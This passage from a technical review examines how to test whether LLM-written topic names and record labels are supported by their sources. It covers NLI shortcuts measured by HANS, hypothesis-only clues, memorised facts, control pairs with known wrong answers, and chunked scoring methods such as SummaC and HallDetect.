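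Even COMPREHEND's descriptions get only 56% support, because about half of them cover little more than two requests. The comparison with outsiders is stricter than that of Zhong and colleagues because it uses the most similar outsider, which tests whether the name separates neighbouring groups. A random outsider is often about something different, so even a vague name can exclude it.

The check against human judgement was less convincing. At least three crowd workers scored each of 30 descriptions. Their average score for members was 66.4%, close to the LLM's 65.7%, but the correlation between two workers' scores for support was only 0.12. The LLM's correlation with the average worker was 0.43, or 0.31 after Balakrishnan and colleagues removed borderline answers. They conclude that the LLM is an effective judge. The evidence supports using it to compare methods over hundreds of descriptions,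 but not to decide whether a particular name is faithful.

None of these studies tested a small NLI model on group names. Testing five statements on 400 documents would take less than ten minutes at the speed that Faujdar and Kadvani measured on a laptop.

### Names written from a sample

An LLM is often given only part of the group it names. Hassane Amadou and colleagues gave an LLM the posts of 20 randomly chosen users from each group, although the largest group had 289,820 members. To check whether the names were consistent, they repeated this with different users until they had used 100 per group. One person then judged whether each name captured the main theme of the sampled posts. This judgment shows whether a name fits the sample, which is easier than fitting the whole group.

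A random sample of 20 members has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing a subgroup that makes up 10% of the group, and a 36% chance of missing one that makes up 5%. The LLM may also leave a minority out of the name even when the sample includes it, as it did with the customer who wanted to cancel a ticket.

The LLM wrote the name to fit the documents it saw, so the remedy is to test the name on other members of the group. If 20 of these, chosen at random, all support the name, one can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the group does. In the group of 289,820, about 40,000 members could still be exceptions. If 100 all support it, the lower bound rises to 97%. These figures assume that every verdict is correct.

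The sample should also be random, because the documents nearest the centre of a group make it look more uniform than it is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one group and one from another, and asked it to identify the one from the other group. It succeeded about 94% of the time when the four came from the centre, but only 72% to 77% of the time when they were random members. A name tested only on central documents will probably seem better supported than it is.

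Diaz-Rodriguez found that a program sorted documents into groups about as accurately with summaries of ten documents as with summaries of the whole group, and that how the ten were chosen made little difference. This doesn't show that names written from ten documents are faithful. A summary of crash reports that wrongly mentions Android could still help the program sort them well, because it is closer to crash reports than to anything else.

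### Topics that the prompt suggests

An LLM can also take a name from its instructions instead of from the documents. In *Addressing Topic Granularity and Hallucination in Large Language Models for Topic Modelling*, Mu, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave four LLMs 100 sports articles and asked for topics related to COVID-19, though the articles contained none. Llama 2 13B invented a COVID-19 topic for 68% of the articles, Llama 2 7B for 49%, Mistral 7B for 13% and GPT-3.5 for none. Adding examples of the kind of topic wanted lowered the first three rates to 29%, 14% and 5%.

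Mu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B to answer that there were no related topics. When they asked for COVID-19 topics in political articles, without examples, its rate of invented topics fell from 46% to 15%. When they asked for topics about vehicles in the same articles, the rate rose from 5% to 26%. Current models probably make such blatant errors less often than these older ones, but it is still worth checking for invented topics when giving an LLM a list of expected topics.

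Testing "This article is about COVID-19" against each article should easily catch these invented topics. It wouldn't catch the more common fault in the experiment, where models ignored the request and returned a topic that the article did support. When asked for vehicle topics in sports articles, the three open models did this at least 89% of the time. Checking whether a name follows the instructions requires a separate test.

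### Reconstructing texts and applying categories

Some checks on topic names don't use entailment. Kosar, De Pauw and Daelemans (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Topic Names via Text Reconstruction*, had an LLM write a text from the topic name alone and compared it with the original. A name that keeps the important information should lead to a closer reconstruction. They measured similarity with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences; BERTScore, which compares words by meaning; and cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of whole texts. They argue that the method also counteracts hallucination and report that it adds information to the usual measures of topic quality, but their conference abstract gives no figures.

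Reconstruction is a useful check on vague names, since an LLM could write almost any text from "Questions about using the banking service". It is less suitable for finding invented details. If "Android" were invented in the name "app crashes on Android", a text written from that name would still resemble a real crash report, and the wrong word might hardly change the similarity. The LLM also has to invent everything the name leaves out, so a good two-word name can score badly.

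*How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), a study of names for groups of research papers, instead assigned each paper to the group whose name and description were most similar to it. It then measured how well this recovered the original groups. This is a good test of whether the names distinguish the groups, but it too misses small false details.

In *PROXANN*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) based a test on how researchers use topics. A person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a group and writes a name for it. The person then sees seven other documents, one at a time, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the name. Finally, the person ranks these documents by how well they represent the category. If the group is sound, the ratings and rankings should agree with the clustering program's scores for the documents. An LLM can do these tasks instead of a person.

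They tested 48 topics from three programs, half from Wikipedia articles and half from summaries of US bills. Each topic had answers from at least three people after careless ones were removed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the ratings, alpha ranged from 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia but only from 0.31 to 0.37 on the bills. It was 0.80 for groups built from Wikipedia's own categories, so the task is clear enough, and much of the disagreement probably comes from incoherent groups.

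The larger LLMs did about as well as a single person. Llama 3.3 70B had a 57% chance of matching or beating a randomly chosen annotator when rating Wikipedia articles, and a 66% chance for the bills. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 22% and 30%. These comparisons gave the LLMs a small allowance for being cheaper than people. The LLMs were less reliable at ranking whole topics by quality, and nearly all their correlations with human rankings were below 0.5. But people's rankings didn't agree with one another much better. A standard automatic measure based on how often the keywords occur together had almost no correlation with the human rankings.

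Hoyle and colleagues point out that the LLM replaces only one annotator, so the test misses disagreement among several, which is a strong sign of a bad group. A more basic problem for testing an existing name is that the annotators write their own names, so the existing one is never tested. Someone reading the three complaints would probably write "app crashes" and apply it consistently to new complaints. The group would then get a good result without anyone checking the "on Android" part of the existing name.

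The protocol is easy to adapt by skipping the first step and giving people the existing name. The question would also have to change, because a crash report that never mentions Android might still get 4 out of 5 for fitting "app crashes on Android". Asking people whether the document states or implies each part of the name would produce a table like the one for the three complaints, with human verdicts to compare with the model's.

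## Errors that entailment models accept

An LLM writes a label from the source record, so even an unsupported label usually reuses many of the record's words. Shared words misled the entailment models that Falke and colleagues tested on news summaries. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set to measure this weakness, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

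### Three shortcuts

HANS tests for three shortcuts that a model might use in place of the sentences' meaning:

| Shortcut | The model accepts any hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
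| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The shortcuts are easy to learn because they usually give the right label. In the MultiNLI training data, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 entailed pairs whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, and only 261 such pairs that were not entailed. In 133 of the 261, the premise had a negation that the hypothesis lacked, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a missing negation means contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, out of almost 393,000, from which it could learn that word order and sentence structure matter.

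HANS contains 10,000 pairs for each shortcut, generated from ten sentence patterns. The shortcut gives the right answer for five of the patterns and the wrong answer for the other five, so a model that follows it gets half the pairs right. The sentences are all plausible statements about doctors, actors, judges and the like, so a model can't reject a hypothesis merely for being odd. HANS combines neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", as a test of support does.

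BERT, then one of the best models, got 84% of ordinary MultiNLI test pairs right. On HANS, it got at least 95% of the entailed pairs right for every shortcut, but its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Guessing would have given 50%. The models nearly always gave one class more than half of the probability, so a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted almost the same pairs.

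The sentences are hard for people too. Online workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so their errors did not come from the shortcuts the models use.

Training can remove the weakness, at least on familiar patterns. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT got nearly everything in HANS right. They then left some patterns out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It correctly rejected every pair like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", up from half before the extra training. But it also wrongly rejected 97% of pairs like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran", all of which it had accepted before.

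### Newer models on the same test

Newer small models do better than BERT on HANS but are far from reliable. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an overall accuracy of 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa after ordinary training. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) report 79.1% for a large version of DeBERTa, the family that many label tests use. If nearly all of DeBERTa's errors were false entailments, as BERT's were in 2019, it accepted about 42% of the non-entailed pairs.

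Errors were just as one-sided in two small LLMs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MultiNLI pairs. Both models got at least 92% of ordinary validation pairs right when neutral and contradiction counted as one label. On HANS, they got over 99% of the entailed pairs right, but only 39% (Llama) and 45% (Qwen) of the non-entailed ones.

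Gao and colleagues also added a warning against the shortcuts to the training prompts, which raised Llama's figure to 42% but lowered Qwen's to 43%. Their own method, which trains the model towards a correct rule and away from a misleading one, reached 48% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. Even with this method, both models accepted about half of the unsupported statements.

The bias also appears in other languages and with other kinds of meaning. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) tested tense and aspect, which show when an action happened and whether it is complete. On the Chinese pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 92.6% of the entailed cases right but only 13.5% of the others. The 70-billion-parameter version got 75.8% of all the Chinese pairs right, compared with 37.3% for the smaller one. Claude 3.5 did best. Maintenance records mix planned work with finished work,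 so a small model could easily accept "Pads replaced" for a job that nobody has done yet.

None of these studies ran HANS on a leading model from late 2026. Such a model would probably do much better, but HANS has been public since 2019, so a high score could partly reflect training on it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, avoided this problem by writing new pairs from recent Wikipedia text. All eight LLMs they tested got at least 93% right on the pairs written without well-known clues. However, these pairs were ordinary inferences and were not chosen for overlapping words.

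New training data won't necessarily remove the word-overlap shortcut. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on the amount of word overlap guessed 57% of the labels correctly before filtering and 40% on the hardest set. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, had an LLM write NLI pairs in the style of MultiNLI. When every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, the label was "entailment" in 92% of the LLM's pairs, compared with 90% in MultiNLI. Training on the LLM's pairs didn't consistently make models worse on HANS, but the pairs contained few counterexamples to the shortcut.

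### Clues in the hypothesis alone

A model can also get the right answer without using the premise. People who write false captions or sentences for an NLI dataset often add "not" or "never". Ravuru and Srivastava report that the odds of a contradiction in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 54% of MultiNLI pairs right, compared with about 33% for guessing.

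They also showed that LLMs use these clues. They wrote some of their new pairs in the style of MultiNLI and others without the usual clues, then deleted every noun. What remained was often meaningless, but the LLMs kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the others. When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the LLMs kept less of that accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the others (62–74%). The advantage on MultiNLI-style pairs after the nouns were deleted therefore seems to depend on the small words that carry the clues. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as length, and most pairs had only one human label.

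Statements written by experts can also contain clues to their labels. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) examined MedNLI, a dataset of statements that doctors wrote about patients' histories. Entailed statements tended to replace a specific condition with a more general one. Neutral statements often named a condition that commonly accompanies or causes the one in the history, and contradictions often used negation or said that the patient was healthy. A classifier could therefore predict the label much better than chance without seeing the history.

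Ayadi and colleagues checked patient summaries with a model trained on MedNLI, so the clues that Herlihy and Rudinger measured in that dataset could affect its predictions. A general label such as "The patient has an infection" resembles an entailed statement, so the model could accept it even when the record mentions no infection. "No sign of infection" resembles a contradiction, so the model could flag it even when the record supports it. An invented cause resembles a neutral statement, so the model might reject it because of that resemblance rather than because the record doesn't support it, and would then also reject causes that the record does give. Herlihy and Rudinger did not measure how the clues affect the checking of labels, so these errors are plausible but their rates are unknown.

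### Facts that the model has memorised

LLMs used as entailment models can also accept a label because of what they learned in training, even if the record doesn't support it. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM for this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. The models were more likely to answer "entailed" if the hypothesis had apparently appeared in their training data, even when the premise was unrelated. Names of people and places helped trigger the memorised facts.

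Those models are old, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a related effect in current ones. They gave six models yes-or-no biomedical questions without the passages containing the evidence. The models kept 64–89% of their above-chance ability to separate "yes" from "no", although the questions contained no useful clues. Answering correctly from memory is a fault when the task is to test whether a source record supports a label.

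Plausibility can have a similar effect when the model has no particular fact to recall. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested reading comprehension with deeply nested sentences. On the most complex sentences, Claude without step-by-step reasoning answered 81% of the easy questions correctly when the content was plausible and 43% when it was not. With reasoning, the figures rose to about 95% and 92%, but reasoning did not reduce the gap for the other two models tested. The study did not test NLI, but it suggests that when a text is hard to follow, a model can rely on what usually happens.

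Memorised facts are a greater risk for encyclopedia entries than for private maintenance records, which the model is unlikely to have seen. General knowledge can still cause errors with maintenance records. For example, the model may accept "Repeated braking wears brake pads" because it is true of almost any brake, even if the record doesn't support it.

### What these errors look like in labels

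The following records and labels are invented. The last column gives the closest measured error rate, if there is one.

| Record | Unsupported label | Evidence that models accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected leak at cooler | Leak at cooler | BERT accepted 92% of HANS pairs that dropped a word like "probably" |
| Pump A replaced pump B | Pump B replaced pump A | BERT accepted all HANS pairs that swapped the roles |
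| No leak found at cooler | Leak found at cooler | Plausible, no rate |
| Oil pressure 2.5 bar | Oil pressure 25 bar | Plausible, no rate for this change alone |
| Brake ran hot, pads worn | Overheating wore out the pads | Plausible, no rate |

The BERT figures from 2019 show that these errors can be very common, but they aren't reliable estimates for newer models. Newer models' overall HANS scores don't show which patterns still cause errors.

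"Suspected leak" is probably the most important case for operational records. The label "Leak at cooler" is an unbroken part of the record, so all three shortcuts lead a model to accept it, and technicians routinely write "suspected", "possible" and "planned". HANS includes a similar pattern with reported speech. BERT accepted 78% of pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker", which is similar to shortening "Operator reports a leak" to "Leak". A simple rule can help by flagging any label that omits a word of doubt next to the matching text in the record.

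A dropped negation may be less of a problem in short records, since about half of the MultiNLI examples where word overlap does not mean entailment involve one. It could still cause errors in a long record, where "no" may be far from the finding, or where a program may cut off the end of the record and remove the sentence that denies the finding. For changed numbers, a rule that compares quantities is safer than relying on the model.

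Labels that turn an association into a cause are harder to catch, because no rule can detect them and HANS does not include this pattern. They also carry two risks at once, because they reuse the record's words and state a causal link that a reader would expect. Any check of the model should test these labels as a separate category.

### Answers with planted errors

Planting errors in a text lets researchers test a checker without waiting for natural mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test with 100 questions and answers from Google's Natural Questions dataset. An LLM wrote five versions of each answer, ranging from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In an example about the Declaration of Independence, the LLM first changed the date from July 4 to August 5, then the year from 1776 to 1781, and eventually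 wrote that the colonies were leaving Spanish rule.

The study compared three ways of scoring each version against the correct answer. In the first, an LLM judge scored the whole answer. In the second, using the evaluation tool RAGAS, GPT-4o-mini split the answer into claims and checked each one. In the third, an LLM split the answer into claims and a DeBERTa NLI model checked them. A good score should fall steadily as errors increase, so its correlation with the amount of error should be close to −1.

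| Method | Correlation with amount of error | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLM judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| LLM splitting, NLI checking | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.94 and −0.96 |

The NLI-based method clearly beat the judges, but the NLI model may not be the reason. RAGAS, which also splits answers into claims but checks them with an LLM, did about as well. The results suggest that checking claims one at a time works better than giving the whole answer one score, and that a small NLI model can check claims about as well as GPT-4o-mini. They don't show how a current leading model would do as a judge, because the judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters and the experiments date from a 2025 workshop paper.

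The correlations also don't give a false-entailment rate. A checker that missed half of the changed facts at every level would still give lower scores to worse answers, and could rank them almost perfectly. Someone testing short labels needs to know how often the checker accepts a label with one changed fact. The planted errors replaced correct facts, so the study provides little evidence about whether checkers catch plausible additions.

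Gharsallah and colleagues also mention earlier research which found that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise the score a specialised entailment checker gives a statement. This matters for labels because people often turn them into sentences by adding a similar phrase, "The record describes". Anyone using such a phrase should check that it doesn't also raise the scores of labels paired with the wrong records.

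### A control with known wrong answers

Users can measure false entailments on their own data by giving the model pairs it should reject. This control starts with perhaps 200 labels that a person has confirmed as supported, and has four parts.

1. Test each label against its own record and count how many the model accepts. Without this step, a model that rejected everything would look perfect.
2. Pair each label with a random record from elsewhere in the archive and count how often the model still answers "entailed".
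3. Repeat this with the most similar record that doesn't support the label, such as another job on the same brake.
4. Return to the correct record and change one detail of the label. Separate sets should cover numbers, dates, part names, swapped roles, missing negations, missing words of doubt and added causes.

A wrong record can support a label by chance, because an archive may contain dozens of records of brake-pad replacements. A person should therefore read the accepted pairs and remove any in which the record does support the label.

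Automatically altered labels also need human review, because the changes may not alter their meaning. In *FACTOID*, Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025) automatically created pairs meant to be contradictory by changing numbers by up to 20%, replacing names and places, moving events to another period and having an LLM paraphrase the result. Human reviewers discarded 20% of the pairs, including "Mark ate an apple" and "An apple was eaten by Mark", which mean the same thing.

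This control works better without paraphrasing, which removes some of the shared words that cause false entailments and makes it unclear which change led to the verdict. The model doesn't need to call an altered label a contradiction. In the main example from Rawte and colleagues, a text names Barack Obama where the source names Joe Biden, and a standard model classes the pair as neutral. They count this as a failure, but a test of support would correctly flag the text.

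Two extra tests can help find the cause of an error. The first pairs each label with an empty record to show which labels score highly on their wording or on memorised facts alone. These scores are more useful for comparing labels than as a rate, because damaged input can push a model towards one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns, one LLM gave the same answer for at least 96% of the pairs on three benchmarks. The second test replaces well-known names with invented ones in both the record and the label. The verdict should stay the same. If it changes from "entailed" to "not entailed", the model was probably relying on memorised facts about the name.

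### Why easy mismatches give too low a rate

Suppose the control gives these results (invented figures):

| 200 pairs of each kind | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label with a random record | 2 | 1% |
| Label with the most similar record | 22 | 11% |
| Label with one detail changed | 58 | 29% |

A model can have a 1% false-entailment rate on random pairs and still wrongly accept many harder ones. A label about brake pads and a record about a gearbox sensor share almost no words, so even a model that only compares words would reject the pair. A program that answers "entailed" whenever every word of the label appears in the record would reject nearly all random pairs, yet it would accept every non-entailed pair in HANS, including those that reverse who paid whom.

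Accuracy on MultiNLI can mislead in the same way. Zhang and Pavlick counted only 241 pairs, out of about 261,000 non-entailed training pairs, whose hypothesis is made entirely of words from the premise. If the test set has a similar proportion, a model could get every such pair wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

An LLM rarely writes a label for the wrong record and much more often gets one detail wrong, so the false-entailment rate for changed details is usually the better guide. If nine in ten unsupported labels had one wrong detail and one in ten belonged to another record, the invented figures would give an expected false-entailment rate of about 26%.

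Even that estimate depends on how closely the changes resemble the LLM's real errors. If most of the changes alter numbers but the LLM's usual mistake is to drop "suspected", an average would overstate how well the entailment model catches the LLM's errors, so the rates for each type of change should stay separate. Only a sample of the LLM's labels that people have checked can give the rate for its actual mistakes.

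## Records longer than the model can read

Many NLI models are configured for at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 400 words for the record and the label together. This is enough for a brake-pad note but not for a 20-page inspection report. The easiest solution is to cut the record short. Researchers still do this; for example, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) limits each source to 400 words. The laptop study by Faujdar and Kadvani shows how much cutting records short can reduce accuracy and how to recover some of the loss.

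### Laptop-scale detectors on HaluEval

The study used *HaluEval*, a benchmark that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built with ChatGPT. It has 10,000 items for each of three tasks: answering a question from a passage, replying in a conversation about given facts, and summarising a news article. For each correct text, ChatGPT wrote two hallucinated versions and chose the more convincing one. In one example, the passage says drivers can reach a road from U.S. Highway 60, but the hallucinated answer is "U.S. Highway 70".

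For each task, Faujdar and Kadvani set thresholds on 1,000 items and tested on another 2,000, about half of them hallucinated. They compared an NLI model with three measures of similarity between the source and the text: BERTScore, cosine similarity and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the two share in the same order. They also tried a weighted average of the NLI and cosine scores. Their main measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated text gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

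| AUC-ROC | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| NLI | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| NLI and cosine similarity | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

On question answering, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did slightly better than NLI, but only by treating *greater* similarity to the source as a sign of hallucination. That rule would work badly for labels, because it would flag a label copied from its record as the most suspicious. It probably works here because of how ChatGPT wrote the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer than the correct ones, and a longer answer can share more words with the passage. The combined score of 0.873 depends partly on the same pattern, so it is a poor guide to performance on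 labels.

The NLI model's false alarms on this task were mostly very short correct answers, such as "two" and "Queen Margrethe II". Faujdar and Kadvani think these gave the model too little material to confirm. The hypothesis was only the answer, so combining the question and answer into a full sentence might have prevented many of these errors. The hallucinations the model missed were fluent and plausible, such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". In dialogue, it missed similar errors, such as the wrong director for a film.

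NLI did little better than chance on summaries. It flagged 71% of the hallucinated summaries, but the reported figures imply that it also flagged about 60% of the faithful ones. The model received only 800 characters of each article, less than a quarter of the median length of 3,458. Faujdar and Kadvani found that the hallucinated summaries it missed each had one altered fact, and the part of the article needed to check that fact wasn't in the shortened premise. When so much text is missing, a faithful summary and its altered version both contain statements that the premise can't support, so their scores barely differ.

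### A longer premise

Faujdar and Kadvani first tested whether the model would do better if it saw more of each article:

| Characters of the article | Median tokens | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 85 | 0.507 |
| 800 | 168 | 0.567 |
| 1,600 | 329 | 0.629 |
| 3,200 | 629 | 0.577 |

The score rose as the premise grew to 512 tokens, then fell. The model still runs on longer inputs because it uses the distances between words instead of fixed positions, but its predictions get worse. It gives no error message, so users need to count the tokens to notice the problem. Even the best setting covered less than half of a typical article, so no single pass could reliably check a whole summary.

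### Scoring each sentence against each chunk

The second follow-up split the article into chunks. It used a method from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, which works as follows:

1. Split the record into M chunks, each short enough for the model, and the label into N sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with the chunk as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. This gives M × N entailment probabilities.
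3. For each sentence, keep the highest probability from any chunk.
4. Combine these N best scores by taking their mean or their minimum, and flag the label if the result is below a threshold.

In an example from Laban and colleagues, an NLI model compared a whole article with a three-sentence summary and gave an entailment probability of 0.91, although the article didn't support the last sentence. When they split both texts into sentences, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported one was easy to identify.

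Faujdar and Kadvani used 800-character chunks with the same NLI model as before. The AUC-ROC on summaries rose from 0.567 to 0.633 with the minimum and 0.683 with the mean. They give no confidence intervals for these gains, but the interval for the original score was 0.542 to 0.592, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Summaries remained harder than the other two tasks.

The method needed about twenty times as many NLI calls. If each call takes as long as before, testing 2,000 summaries would take about three hours on the laptop instead of nine minutes. A one-sentence label would need far fewer calls, only five for a typical article. Faujdar and Kadvani limited the method to ten chunks and six sentences, so it would miss an error in a seventh sentence. Anyone reusing these settings for long records should raise both limits.

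Splitting a record into chunks helps some models more than others. On six sets of news summaries, Laban and colleagues found that a model trained on MultiNLI had a balanced accuracy of 56.4% when comparing whole summaries with whole articles, and 70.3% when comparing individual sentences from each. A model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, scored 72.1% with either method, and 73.1% when comparing each summary sentence with the whole article. These articles were fairly short, but the result is a good reason to try the whole record first if it fits within the model's input limit.

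Much of SummaC's success also comes from better models. In 2019, Falke and colleagues had already tried keeping the best score for each summary sentence and averaging those scores, but the method performed poorly. Laban and colleagues found that one of the older model types from that study still performed badly on their benchmark.

### Mean or minimum

Suppose an LLM describes a long service report in two sentences, and a program splits the report into two chunks. The scores are invented:

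| Sentence | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew replaced the brake pads. | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| The crew changed the gearbox oil. | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The mean of the best scores is 0.575, so the description passes a threshold of 0.5 even though the report doesn't support the oil change. The minimum is 0.20, so the description fails if the minimum is used instead. The minimum matches the definition of support, because every part of a label has to follow from the record. An unsupported part also lowers the mean less as a description gets longer. The unsupported sentence in the SummaC example would pass too, since the mean there is 0.67.

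The mean nevertheless gave better results in both studies. Laban and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 72.1% with the mean and 68.8% with the minimum, probably because a single false alarm can lower the minimum. If the model wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences and these errors are independent, the minimum will flag 47% of fully supported six-sentence summaries. For short descriptions, reporting a verdict for each sentence is better because it avoids having to choose between the mean and the minimum. For a one-sentence label, the two are the same.

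Taking the best chunk creates the opposite problem, because each extra chunk gives an unsupported sentence another chance to pass. If each chunk has a 2% chance of being wrongly judged to entail the sentence, again assuming independence, the chance of at least one false entailment in ten chunks is 18%. A threshold chosen on short records may therefore be too low for long ones.

### Subtracting the strongest contradiction

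The method above ignores contradictions, so a label passes if one chunk supports it, even if the next chunk contradicts it. In *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used both entailment and contradiction between the source and the output, and did five percentage points better than other NLI methods that needed no extra training. HallDetect, described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, also uses both.

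HallDetect has an LLM split the text into atomic claims. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks, and compares each claim with every chunk. The score for a claim c is

S(c) = max P(entailment | chunk, c) − max P(contradiction | chunk, c)

where the two maxima can come from different chunks. The hallucination score is one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores, and HallDetect flags the text if this is 0.5 or more. If any claim scores zero or less, the hallucination score is automatically 1.

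The paper illustrates this with an article about a transit plan, using made-up probabilities. The claim "Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion" gets 0.18 for entailment, from a sentence about a council member who voted against it, and 0.86 for contradiction, from a sentence in which the mayor praises the plan. The score is 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68, so HallDetect flags the summary. A claim about underground parking, which the article never mentions, scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15.

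The second result depends on luck, because the contradiction score of 0.21 came from a sentence about bus routes. If that score had been 0.02, the claim would have scored 0.04 and avoided the automatic penalty. In a text with nine other claims scoring 0.89 each, the hallucination score would then be about 0.35, and the text would pass despite the invented parking. This is less of a risk for a label with one claim, because it passes only if its entailment score exceeds its contradiction score by more than 0.5.

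The following table compares HallDetect with a single pass of the same NLI model over the whole document. The ranges cover results across the three LLMs used to split the texts.

| Benchmark | F1, single pass | F1, HallDetect | Precision, HallDetect | Recall, HallDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.638 | 0.734–0.771 | 0.580–0.643 | 0.961–1.000 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.286 | 0.333–0.362 | 0.209–0.224 | 0.818–0.947 |
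| Summaries with planted errors | 0.465 | 0.678–0.731 | 0.533–0.623 | 0.864–0.952 |
| Biomedical answers | 0.429 | 0.455–0.672 | 0.305–0.512 | 0.893–0.980 |

HallDetect found nearly all the hallucinated news summaries, whereas the single pass found 52%. But HallDetect also produced many false alarms. If half of the news summaries were hallucinated, the reported figures would mean it flagged between 53% and 72% of the faithful ones. Flagging every summary would then give an F1 of 0.67. On dialogue summaries, almost four in five of its flags were wrong. On biomedical answers, a simple similarity score got an F1 of 0.603, higher than HallDetect's when it used one of the three LLMs.

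The experiment also can't separate the effect of chunking from the effect of splitting the text into claims, because the single pass did neither. The paper acknowledges this and lists a comparison with SummaC among the tests still to do.

HallDetect's chunking has two other weaknesses for long records. The number of chunks is fixed, so their size grows with the record. A sixteenth of a 16,000-word report is 1,000 words, which is still too long for the model, so the program cuts off the excess. Short chunks can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which the paper identifies as a source of false contradictions. Similarly, in a maintenance report covering several jobs, "The pads were worn" could seem to contradict a passage about new pads on another brake.

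### When the best chunk gives the wrong answer

Some labels can't be checked against one chunk at a time, even by a perfect model. These examples are invented:

| Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Label | Best chunk | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine 14, work on main brake | Pads replaced | Turbine 14: brake pads replaced | Not supported | Supported |
| Leak at cooler | Correction: leak was at pump, cooler is dry | Leak at cooler | Supported | Contradicted |
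| March: two pads replaced this year | June: two more pads replaced | Two pads replaced this year | Supported | Contradicted |
| Morning check: no leaks found | Afternoon check: leak at pump | No leaks found | Supported | Contradicted |

The first problem, support spread over several passages, is common in summaries. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) used shared words to estimate which source sentences each summary sentence drew on. In the four datasets they plotted, 18% to 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one source sentence. In long government reports, those source sentences were at least 15 sentences apart in 64% of cases, so slightly larger chunks wouldn't have brought them together.

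The InFusE method builds a premise for each summary sentence by ranking the source sentences by entailment score and adding them one at a time until the probability of "neutral" stops falling. This ranking may give a low score to a sentence that supports only part of a claim. To try to correct this, InFusE also tests whether the summary sentence entails the source sentence. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) found that simple text similarity ranked such partial evidence better than trained NLI models did. A reasonable procedure is therefore to find the relevant passages by similarity, join them in their original order, and use NLI only to judge whether they support the label.

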